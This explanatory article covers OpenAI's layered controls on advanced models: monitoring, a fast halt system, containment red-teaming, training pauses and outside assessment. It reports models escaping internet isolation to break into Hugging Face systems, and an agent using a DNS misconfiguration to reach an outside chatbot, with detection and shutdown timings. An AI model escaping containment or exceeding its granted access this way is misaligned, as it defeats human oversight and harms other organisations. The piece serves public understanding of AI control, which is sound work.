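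During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models off the internet and monitors them, because it does not yet trust their training alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so isolation no longer offers much protection. OpenAI then depends more on the model's behaviour, automated checks and monitoring.

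Two failures in 2026 show why the company wants several layers. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, so a safety case that assumed the agent had no way out would have been wrong.

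The monitoring worked better in September. It detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. But stopping the job took 2.5 hours. OpenAI has since built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this does not shorten the time a person takes to decide. The default is also better designed, because the most advanced research models stop producing output if the control system itself fails, so they do not continue without supervision.

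OpenAI also assigns teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the containment. This is like planting errors to test a clerk, and it can expose a false assumption before an accident does. If the models fail, that is reassuring only about the methods they tried.

This way of working can delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added new blocks. It had already paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such pauses are easier to justify for a model that has broken into another company's systems than for a tool that sorts invoices.

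The greatest weakness is that OpenAI judges its own evidence. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both belong to the organisation that wants to train and sell the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that will examine its work. In the plan Constantin describes, outsiders would test whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether staff followed its conditions. The developer would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

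Outside assessors can expose weaknesses in an argument that insiders have stopped noticing. But unless the assessors can also block a release, the company still decides whether it has met its own burden of proof.
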